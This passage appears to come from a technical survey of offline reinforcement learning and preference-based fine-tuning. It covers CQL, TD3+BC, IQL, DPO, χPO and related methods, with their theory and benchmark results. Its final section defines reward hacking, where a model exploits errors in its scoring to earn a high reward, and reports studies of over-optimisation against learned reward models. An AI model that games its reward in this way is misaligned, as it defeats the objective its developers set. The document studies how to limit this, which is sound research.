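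Buckman and colleagues tested the offline theory's qualitative predictions on a small grid world with 2,000 recorded transitions, varying the behaviour that generated the data from random to optimal. As the theory predicts, the plain learner did well only when the data were varied, and imitation did well only when the data came from good behaviour. A learner with a proper uncertainty penalty did best overall.

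The neural-network version had no usable estimate of uncertainty, so it penalised departures from the recorded behaviour instead. On four simple video games with 500,000 transitions each, this cruder learner did as well as imitation when the data came from a near-optimal player, and somewhat better when the data were more varied. On Freeway, one of the four games, it barely improved on imitation, although the plain learner came close to optimal play when the data were moderately random.

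## Offline reinforcement learning in practice: from penalties to imitation

Pessimistic value iteration penalises an action according to how little data there is on it, but counting trials doesn't help when a robot hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reported in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods that estimated uncertainty explicitly had generally performed poorly, because the estimates must be very accurate. Practitioners turned to quantities that are easier to compute, most of which measure how far a policy departs from the recorded behaviour.

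Researchers have compared these methods mainly on D4RL, a public collection of data from simulated robots. It scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

### Conservative Q-learning

Most of the methods train a network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The training target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's objective. In its basic form, training minimises the average over the record of

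α · [ Q(s, π) − Q(s, record) ] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here Q(s, π) is the average estimate for the actions that the current policy would choose in state s, and Q(s, record) is the average for the actions recorded there. The bracketed term lowers the first average and raises the second, and α sets how strongly it does so.

If the critic can store a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows that each update lowers an estimate by

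α · ( π(a|s) / π_rec(a|s) − 1 )

where π_rec is the recorded behaviour. Suppose that the record contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the new policy would choose each half of the time. CQL lowers the estimate for B by 4α and raises the estimate for A by 0.44α. The policy's average value falls by 1.78α, which *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies as a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Pearson χ² divergence.

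This ratio takes the place of an uncertainty estimate. For a given α, the penalty on B is the same whether the record contains ten trials of B or 100,000, as long as those are 10% of all trials.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy's average value under the critic is no higher than its true value. The estimates for single actions can still be too high, as the one for A may be. They chose this weaker bound because a bound on every action would lower the estimates more than necessary. The theorem holds only if every action the policy may take appears in the record and α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. In the example, α must exceed 0.56 if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the state has been visited 10,000 times. If the policy chose B only 15% of the time, α would have to exceed 36,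 because the penalty almost vanishes as the policy approaches the recorded behaviour while the sampling error remains.

The algorithm people run differs from the one in this theorem because it replaces the policy's average with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp Q(s, a), so that it can update the policy and the critic together. Another theorem covers this version if the policy changes slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a lower learning rate than the critic. They also extended the basic bound to linear functions and, by an approximation, to neural networks. But they did not compute α from the theorem. They used a rule that adjusts it automatically during training on robot tasks, and a fixed constant on Atari games.

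The bound nevertheless seemed to hold on the three tasks where it was checked. CQL's estimates were below the returns that the policies earned, while rival methods tended to overestimate them. CQL also did far better on mixed data. When trained on a record of random and expert behaviour for a simulated walker, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's score on two tasks with mixed data fell as the share of random data rose. The ratio in the penalty formula may explain the drop. A policy that always takes the expert's action incurs a penalty of α if that action accounts for half of the recorded actions, but 9α if it accounts for a tenth.

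### A single imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they could change in an ordinary algorithm to make it work offline. They started from TD3, which trains a critic and a policy, and left the critic's objective alone. Their method, TD3+BC, changes the policy's objective to the average of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

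The second term is behaviour cloning, or imitation, which penalises the policy by the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. The weight λ equals 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, which keeps the two terms in proportion. If the recorded action is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, moving to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.09, so the move increases the objective only if it raises Q by more than 3.6% of its average size.

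Distance from the recorded action is an even rougher substitute for uncertainty than CQL's ratio. If half of the recorded drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the imitation term is smallest when the policy drives straight at it. Fujimoto and Gu gave no bound on the return and wrote that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another.

TD3+BC matched or beat the more elaborate methods on most tests. It scored a total of 979 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for imitation alone, although CQL's published code scored lower than its inventors had reported. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours on the same machine. CQL's inventors had described it as an addition of about 20 lines of code, but Fujimoto and Gu found several other changes in the program, such as a different network and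 an initial phase of pure imitation. Removing these changes sharply lowered CQL's scores on many tasks.

They also found that every offline policy they examined, including those trained with their own method, had some episodes far below its average, whereas a policy trained by ordinary trial and error performs about equally well from one episode to the next. Scores also swung between evaluations near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. A lower bound on average return would not rule out bad episodes either, and a user who can test a policy only once has no way to notice them.

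### Learning only from recorded actions

CQL and TD3+BC both ask the critic about actions that nobody tried. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided such queries altogether. Their method, IQL, has three steps:

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the critic's estimates for the recorded actions, with a weight of τ on errors where the estimate is above V and 1 − τ where it is below.
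2. Fit the critic Q(s, a) to the recorded reward plus the discounted V of the next state.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q − V)).

With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. Raising τ moves V towards the value of the best recorded action. If a good action worth 1 makes up 10% of the record and the rest are worth 0, V is 0.10 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7 and 0.50 at 0.9. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V approaches the value of the best policy restricted to recorded actions as τ approaches 1. Their proof applies to exact solutions of these equations and gives no lower bound on the return of a policy trained from a limited record.

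IQL uses the record in place of an uncertainty estimate, by ignoring actions outside it. But it can still overrate rare actions that happened to pay well. In the earlier example, the record has 990 trials of the best option, which always pays 0.5, and one trial of each of ten poor options. If two of the poor options happened to pay 1, picking the highest average always chooses one of those two. IQL would choose one of them about 1% of the time with τ = 0.7 and β = 3, the settings Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion. With their settings for mazes, τ = 0.9 and β = 10, it would do so about 17% of the time, even with their cap on the weights.

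The maze tasks needed the bolder settings because their data contain few or no complete good routes. A learner has to join parts of different attempts, and a value estimate close to the average shrinks too quickly with distance from the goal. On six maze datasets, IQL's scores totaled 378, compared with 304 for CQL and 164 for TD3+BC, which almost never reached the goal in the largest mazes. On nine locomotion datasets, the three methods scored within about 3% of each other.

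### Which parts do the work

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added to TD3+BC several design choices that had become common in the field. Their method, ReBRAC, uses deeper networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic. Like TD3+BC, it penalises the policy for the distance between its action and the recorded one, but it also subtracts a second penalty of the same form from the critic's target. The table shows average scores over 18 locomotion datasets, 6 maze datasets and 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand.

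| Method | Substitute for the uncertainty estimate | Locomotion | Mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Policy's probability relative to the record's | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| TD3+BC | Distance from the recorded action | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| IQL | Presence and frequency in the record | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| ReBRAC | Distance, charged to policy and critic | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC and IQL with the same procedure they used for their own method but took CQL's scores from earlier papers, so the comparison with CQL is less fair.

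An ablation of ReBRAC removed one component at a time. The overall average fell by 84% without the imitation penalty on the policy, by 47% without layer normalisation, and by only 0.9% without the penalty on the critic. The critic penalty is the part of ReBRAC closest to pessimistic value iteration, since it lowers value estimates and passes the reduction back to earlier steps. It may matter so little because the imitation penalty already keeps the policy near actions the critic was trained on. Layer normalisation, which has no connection with the theory of pessimism, also seems to keep the critic's estimates from growing wildly outside the data.

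TD3+BC remains in use as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches it in 2026 as a simple and strong baseline.

### When imitation alone is enough

If imitation does most of the work, a practitioner may wonder whether to bother with a critic. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared bounds on the shortfall from the best policy. They assumed that the total return is at most 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

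imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimism: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

C* is again the coverage ratio of the best policy, S is the number of states, H is 1/(1 − γ) and N is the number of recorded transitions. Imitation already achieves the best possible rate when the record is perfect (C* = 1), but if the record has any flaw, the first term of its error bound does not shrink as N grows.

With 1,000 states, H = 100 and a nearly perfect dataset (C* = 1.001), the bounds at 10 million transitions are 0.06 for imitation and 0.11 for pessimism. At 100 million transitions, pessimism has the smaller bound, 0.033 compared with 0.051 for imitation.

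In experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, Kumar, Hong and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning could beat imitation even when both learned from expert data. They say that sparse rewards and noisy data favour offline reinforcement learning. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, and Kumar, Hong and colleagues suspect this may be partly due to how carefully each group tuned its methods.

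### Choosing how cautious to be

Every method above has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is, and the best value varies from task to task. In the IQL experiments, β was 10 for mazes, 3 for locomotion, and 0.5 for a simulated kitchen and the robot hand. Researchers usually choose such settings by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the best, even though the offline setting forbids new trials.

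Many papers also did not report how many trials they used. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), by Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov, proposed reporting the best score a user can expect after trying a given number of policies in the real environment. With few trials, plain imitation was often the better choice.

Tarasov and colleagues applied the same measure to their own comparison. A user who could try only one randomly chosen setting would do better with IQL than with ReBRAC on locomotion (65.0 against 62.0) and on the robot hand (53.1 against 44.1). After ten trials, ReBRAC leads on both, by 75.6 to 73.6 and by 58.6 to 54.1. Ten trials are easy to run in a simulator, but a hospital would have to treat patients under ten policies, some of them bad, to find the best one.

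Some researchers choose settings using only historical data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used such data to train controllers that decide how long buses should wait at stops, and compared the critic's estimate for each setting with the return the controller achieved. The settings whose controllers learned nothing useful had low estimates as well as low returns, so the critic could at least help rule them out.

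*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a more general tool, TOReL, whose predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On ten tasks, the paper compares TOReL with standard ways of estimating a policy's value from data. TOReL's predictions correlated this well on six of them, and the best alternative's on four. This is progress, but a user with a new task can't tell whether TOReL's predictions will correlate with true performance on it.

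A more modest remedy is to tune less. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses the same settings for every task in a family, on the grounds that tuning for each dataset overstates how well a method would work in practice. But its values of τ and β still differ between families and come from earlier work on the same benchmarks. A company with an unfamiliar machine has no such earlier work to draw on. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several other evaluation schemes, some of which allow a limited number of real trials.

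### A thousand times more data

D4RL-style datasets usually contain about a million transitions. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard simulated tasks, which included rearranging cubes, solving a button puzzle with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They tested IQL, SAC+BC (a relative of TD3+BC), CRL (which learns values by contrasting examples) and an imitation method.

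None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Success rates often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, improved results somewhat on some tasks but made no difference or worsened them on others. Nine further experiments with settings such as learning rates and batch sizes did not change the overall result.

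Park and colleagues blame long horizons, because bootstrapping errors add up over a long task. To isolate the effect, they built a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. In the longest chain, a critic that learns one step at a time has to pass values back through 4,096 updates, while one that adds up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate needs only 64 updates. The one-step version deteriorated faster as the chain grew, even though the data covered every state and action.

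Adding up several rewards also improved results on the robot tasks. The best method overall, SHARSA, divides a task into shorter parts. It generates candidate intermediate goals by imitating the recorded data, picks one using a value estimate, and uses a second imitation policy to choose the actions that reach it.

These experiments provide little evidence about pessimism, which is meant for data with poor coverage. Park and colleagues wanted to study long tasks in isolation, so they gave the learners data with good coverage and dropped test goals that might have required unfamiliar behaviour. They also did not test CQL. Their results show that even with good coverage, more data and bigger networks may not be enough for long tasks.

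### Doing without the penalty

In Ni and colleagues' two-option example, a cautious agent stayed with a known option for all 100 rounds. Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, takes the opposite approach and does not penalise uncertainty. It trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data and treats them as equally plausible. The agent practises in one randomly chosen model at a time and learns to maximise its average return across the models. It remembers what has happened so far, so during use it can work out which kind of environment it is in.

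NEUBAY still measures uncertainty, by how much its 100 models disagree. In the two-option example, they disagreed about ten times as much about the untried option. NEUBAY stops an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the record, whereas a conservative agent would turn the disagreement into a penalty. Runs often lasted for hundreds of steps. Stopping them much earlier cut the average locomotion score from 80.1 to 22.5, because the agent then relied more on the critic's inflated estimates.

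Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. Its average was below that of the best conservative rival in every group:

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the robot hand and the mazes, the table compares NEUBAY with the best methods that also learn a model of the environment. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 datasets, though the gain was statistically significant on only 3.

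NEUBAY did worst on datasets with narrow coverage, which fits the argument about coverage but doesn't show in the averages. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with middling behaviour and narrow coverage, compared with 5 of 7 with middling behaviour and moderate coverage and 5 of 11 with poor behaviour. When a dataset contains little beyond one way of acting, 100 models trained on it may all be wrong in the same way, in which case averaging over them would not correct the error.

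Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left the locomotion average almost unchanged, while a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one narrow dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, every penalty hurt performance. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. They tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, as their rivals did, so NEUBAY has the same tuning problem.

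### Large networks and real robots

Conservative losses have worked at larger scale. Park and colleagues acknowledge that earlier projects scaled offline learning to more tasks, though not necessarily to harder ones. In 2022 Aviral Kumar, who had led the work on CQL, and colleagues used its loss to train single networks with up to 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 Atari games. Larger networks performed better, and CQL beat imitation-style methods most clearly when the recorded play was poor.

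Google DeepMind's Q-Transformer (2023) applied a similar idea to real robot arms. Its loss pushes the estimated returns of unrecorded actions towards zero, the lowest possible return in tasks where the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robots learned from failed attempts as well as human demonstrations, and did better than policies trained by imitation. Both projects kept the conservative term, but neither proved a minimum level of performance for the trained network.

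The general-purpose robot models of 2025 relied mainly on imitation. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its π0.5 model mainly to imitate demonstrations by human operators. Its π*0.6 model, from November 2025, brought back a value estimate but not a conservative penalty. A separate network estimates whether each recorded action made success more or less likely than expected. The policy learns to imitate both good and bad actions, each labelled as such, and is given the "good" label when it controls the robot.

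Physical Intelligence also let the robots practise, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. It added the results to the training data, so training was no longer purely offline.

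## Learning from human preferences with guarantees

The robot datasets in D4RL record a reward for every action. In RLHF, developers have to estimate the reward from people's comparisons of answers, which are easier to give than scores. The estimate is least reliable for answers unlike those compared. Learning from these comparisons is offline learning with one decision per episode, the choice of a whole answer. Theorists have adapted pessimism to this setting, and some of their methods need only a small change to the training code.

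### From comparisons to a reward

Most of this work assumes a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and the probability that a person prefers a to another answer b is

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward by choosing the function that makes the recorded judgements most probable. If a beats b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference is ln(73/27), or 0.99. But if people compared the two answers only once, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted difference grows, so the estimate reaches whatever limit the designer has set, which can be more extreme than the estimate from 100 comparisons.

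### The worst reward that fits the comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proposed a pessimistic version of this fit. They assume that the reward is θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a list of d known features and θ is a list of unknown weights. For a language model, the features could be the signals that enter the network's last layer. The method has four steps:

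1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which gives θ̂.
2. Compute Σ, the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, where z is the difference between the two answers' features.
3. Keep every θ in the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ f².
4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The size of the ellipsoid depends on

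f = (c/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

Here δ is the probability of failure, c is an unspecified constant, and γ = p(1 − p), where p is the highest win probability that the assumed limits on the reward allow. If p is 99%, 1/γ² is about 10,000, compared with 16 if all answers are evenly matched. When one answer nearly always wins, comparisons reveal little about how much better it is, so the method needs more of them.

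The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. Apart from a small term that keeps Σ invertible, the lowest reward for a policy with average features φ_π is

θ̂·φ_π − f · √(φ_πᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_π)

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so the method measures features relative to a reference answer. The penalty has the same form as the one in pessimistic value iteration for linear problems, and the guarantee is similar. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's penalty.

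Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. B is much worse than C but still has a 27% chance of winning their one comparison. The last column shows the plain estimate if B wins.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
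| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B share the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. The estimate of that weight therefore depends on the single comparison with C, which pushes it to its limit. The plain learner then chooses A, which is 1.0 worse than D. Its expected shortfall stays near 0.27 however many times people compare A with B.

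With C as the reference answer, the pessimistic penalty on A and B does not shrink as n grows, because only one comparison tests the first feature. The penalty on D shrinks as 1/√n, so the learner avoids A and B and eventually chooses D. If c is 1 and the confidence level is 95%, it takes about 50 million comparisons to switch from C to D, but its shortfall until then is only 0.1. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations of this example, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall already shrank as the data grew, so they presumably used a smaller penalty or another reference answer.

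### Direct preference optimisation

Ordinary RLHF maximises the fitted reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. The best policy for this objective has a simple formula:

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β ln( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

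The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It then trains the policy in one step by maximising the sum over comparisons of

ln σ( β ln[π(a₊|x)/π_ref(a₊|x)] − β ln[π(a₋|x)/π_ref(a₋|x)] )

where a₊ is the preferred answer and a₋ the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still trusts the plain estimate.

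*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with three answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the best answer beat the middling one. Any policy that gives the middling answer zero probability maximizes DPO's objective, however it divides the rest. One such policy gives half to the best answer and half to the worthless one, which lowers the average reward from 0.675 to 0.5.

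### A stronger charge than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent such failures. If the compared answers came from the reference policy, the fitted reward is accurate on average for that policy's answers. For another policy π, the average error can be larger by a factor of about √C_π, where

C_π = average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over the answers that π gives

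Apart from constants, C_π is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the same measure by which CQL lowers a policy's estimated value. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 10%, it adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to C_π. The reward error may therefore be a hundred times larger, while the KL penalty barely increases.

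χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref with z + ln z. It also clips extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and R, DPO's KL penalty lets the best policy multiply an answer's probability by up to e^(R/β). The extra term lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21, respectively.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The remaining answer is also worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner can't distinguish them. If it guesses wrong and β is 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 96%, while χPO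 gives it 0.5%. Raising β to about 0.15 prevents this failure, though DPO still falls short of the safe answer's value by about ten times as much as χPO does at 0.05. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no value of β works for DPO.

With a suitable β, χPO provably falls short of any chosen policy π by at most a quantity proportional to √(C_π/n). The suitable β depends on C_π, which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C_π gives a weaker bound, proportional to C_π/√n.

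In one test, Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters, was trained to summarise online posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

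χPO is far more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training. But the top row is the usual setting for DPO, and there the difference is well within the margin of error. A developer who can test several settings and keep the best one would gain little from χPO on this task.

### An adversary inside the supervised loss

Liu and colleagues start from a max-min problem without a sharply bounded uncertainty set:

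max over π of min over r of { w · [ r(π) − r(base) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ] + loss(r) }

Here r(π) is the average reward of π, and r(base) is the average reward of a baseline policy. The loss measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and w is a weight. The adversary may choose a reward function that lowers the policy's reward, but the loss penalizes any choice that contradicts the comparisons.

If the max and the min can be swapped, the optimisation over policies becomes the KL-regularised problem that DPO solves in closed form. The same substitution then reduces the whole objective to the DPO loss plus wβ times the average of −ln π(a|x) over the baseline's answers. If the baseline consists of the preferred answers in the data, the added term is the standard supervised loss for imitating them. In the example with three answers, this term moves all the probability to the best one. Before this proof,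 other researchers had added a supervised loss to preference training without a theory of why it helped.

Exchanging the max and the min requires a condition close to convexity. For any two reward functions in the class, the class must also contain a mixture of them or an equally good substitute. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks is seldom another network of the same size. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail in much the same way as DPO. Liu and colleagues trained two series of seven-billion-parameter models, and their method beat DPO on standard chat benchmarks. The supervised loss seems to help at that size, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because its condition doesn't hold for these models.

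### How well the premises fit language models

The ellipsoid method needs linear rewards with fixed features. In practice, developers train the whole reward network, so the features change during the fit. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear reward functions, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data. They write that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for a neural network, and suggest CQL and IQL as heuristic approximations. Treating every parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model as a feature would require a matrix Σ with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) say that ellipsoid penalties offer no guidance towards a practical method for modern language models. They cite one exception,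 which uses a related idea to encourage exploration, the opposite of pessimism.

All these proofs also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. No reward function can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can take any form, good coverage of one best policy is not enough for a guarantee. They construct two problems that no algorithm can tell apart, however many comparisons it has, so every algorithm falls short by a constant amount on at least one of them. A version of χPO trained by self-play has a guarantee, but it needs broader coverage.

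Even when the model holds, the bound for χPO contains the factor e^(2R). If the best answer beats the worst 99% of the time, that factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 99⁴, or about 96 million. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that it appears in all earlier work.

χPO's guarantee further requires that the compared answers came from the reference policy. That is often false. UltraFeedback, a common dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities an outside developer can't see. The guarantee for the supervised loss is slightly looser, since it needs only a known baseline policy that the data cover well.

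Barla and colleagues removed this premise in February 2026. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part with a modified DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. (The full rule also corrects for differences in the models' average rewards.) An answer that only one model favours therefore gets little weight. Suppose one model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10%, and another 50%, 10% and 40%. The minimums are 50%, 10% and 10%, which rescale to about 71%, 14% and 14%.

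There are too many possible answers to add up their minimums, so PEPO draws an answer from one of the models and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that answer divided by the probability that model gives it. In the example, this takes 1.4 attempts on average, and it takes more when the models disagree more. For the main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that works one token at a time.

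The proof covers only the tabular case, in which the learner treats every prompt and answer as a separate item. The bound on the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the bound is of no practical use for a language model. The theorem would also require more than 7,500 models in the ensemble, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments.

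PEPO nevertheless did well on UltraFeedback. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model on a chat benchmark, measured at that method's best point in training.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO also performed well on a model with 34 billion parameters, the largest that any of these groups reported testing. According to Barla and colleagues, finding a guarantee that needs neither the tabular setting nor a known source of answers is an open problem.

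### When the plain estimate is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether pessimism is needed at all. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps each answer's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Answers drawn from the reference policy therefore cover, to some degree, every policy that could be optimal. This doesn't hold without the penalty, because the best policy may then always give an answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

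The online algorithm repeatedly fits the preferences by maximum likelihood and adopts the best policy for that fit, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Each round, it collects a comparison between answers from the current and reference policies. Its total regret over T rounds grows only as the logarithm of T. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε², and the data need to cover only one good policy. As with the nominal design in linear-quadratic control, the loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error. In simulations, acting on the plain estimate did about as well as the optimistic and pessimistic methods.

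The result requires the true model to be among the candidate models. It holds for preferences of any form, which seems to conflict with the impossibility proof by Huang and colleagues, but the two use different measures of success. Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the score, while Huang and colleagues count only what people prefer.

A guarantee on the penalised score is enough for a developer who wants the model to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake. It is much weaker if the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward. Suppose the best answer to each prompt has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference policy. A policy that always gives the best answer has a KL divergence of 6.9, so a policy with the best possible penalised score can still fall short of it by up to 6.9β in true reward. Keeping that shortfall below 0.1 requires a β of about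 0.014. The online regret bound also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 10³⁰ at that β.

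## How language-model developers limit over-optimisation

Published accounts of how companies train large language models seldom describe methods with guarantees. Most developers instead use heuristics to limit over-optimisation, which happens when training raises a learned reward so far that performance on the true objective gets worse. Reward hacking, a closely related term, means that a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring.

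### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires comparing the learned reward with a true one, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on its labels for up to 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each of these and scored the results with the large model.

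They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Best-of-n moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward, R, followed these curves:

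reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the early gain faster, and a larger b makes errors start to outweigh the gains sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then writes answers that are far too long.

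Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

- For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b times d.
- For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd. The peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain there is a²/(4b).

With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

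| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

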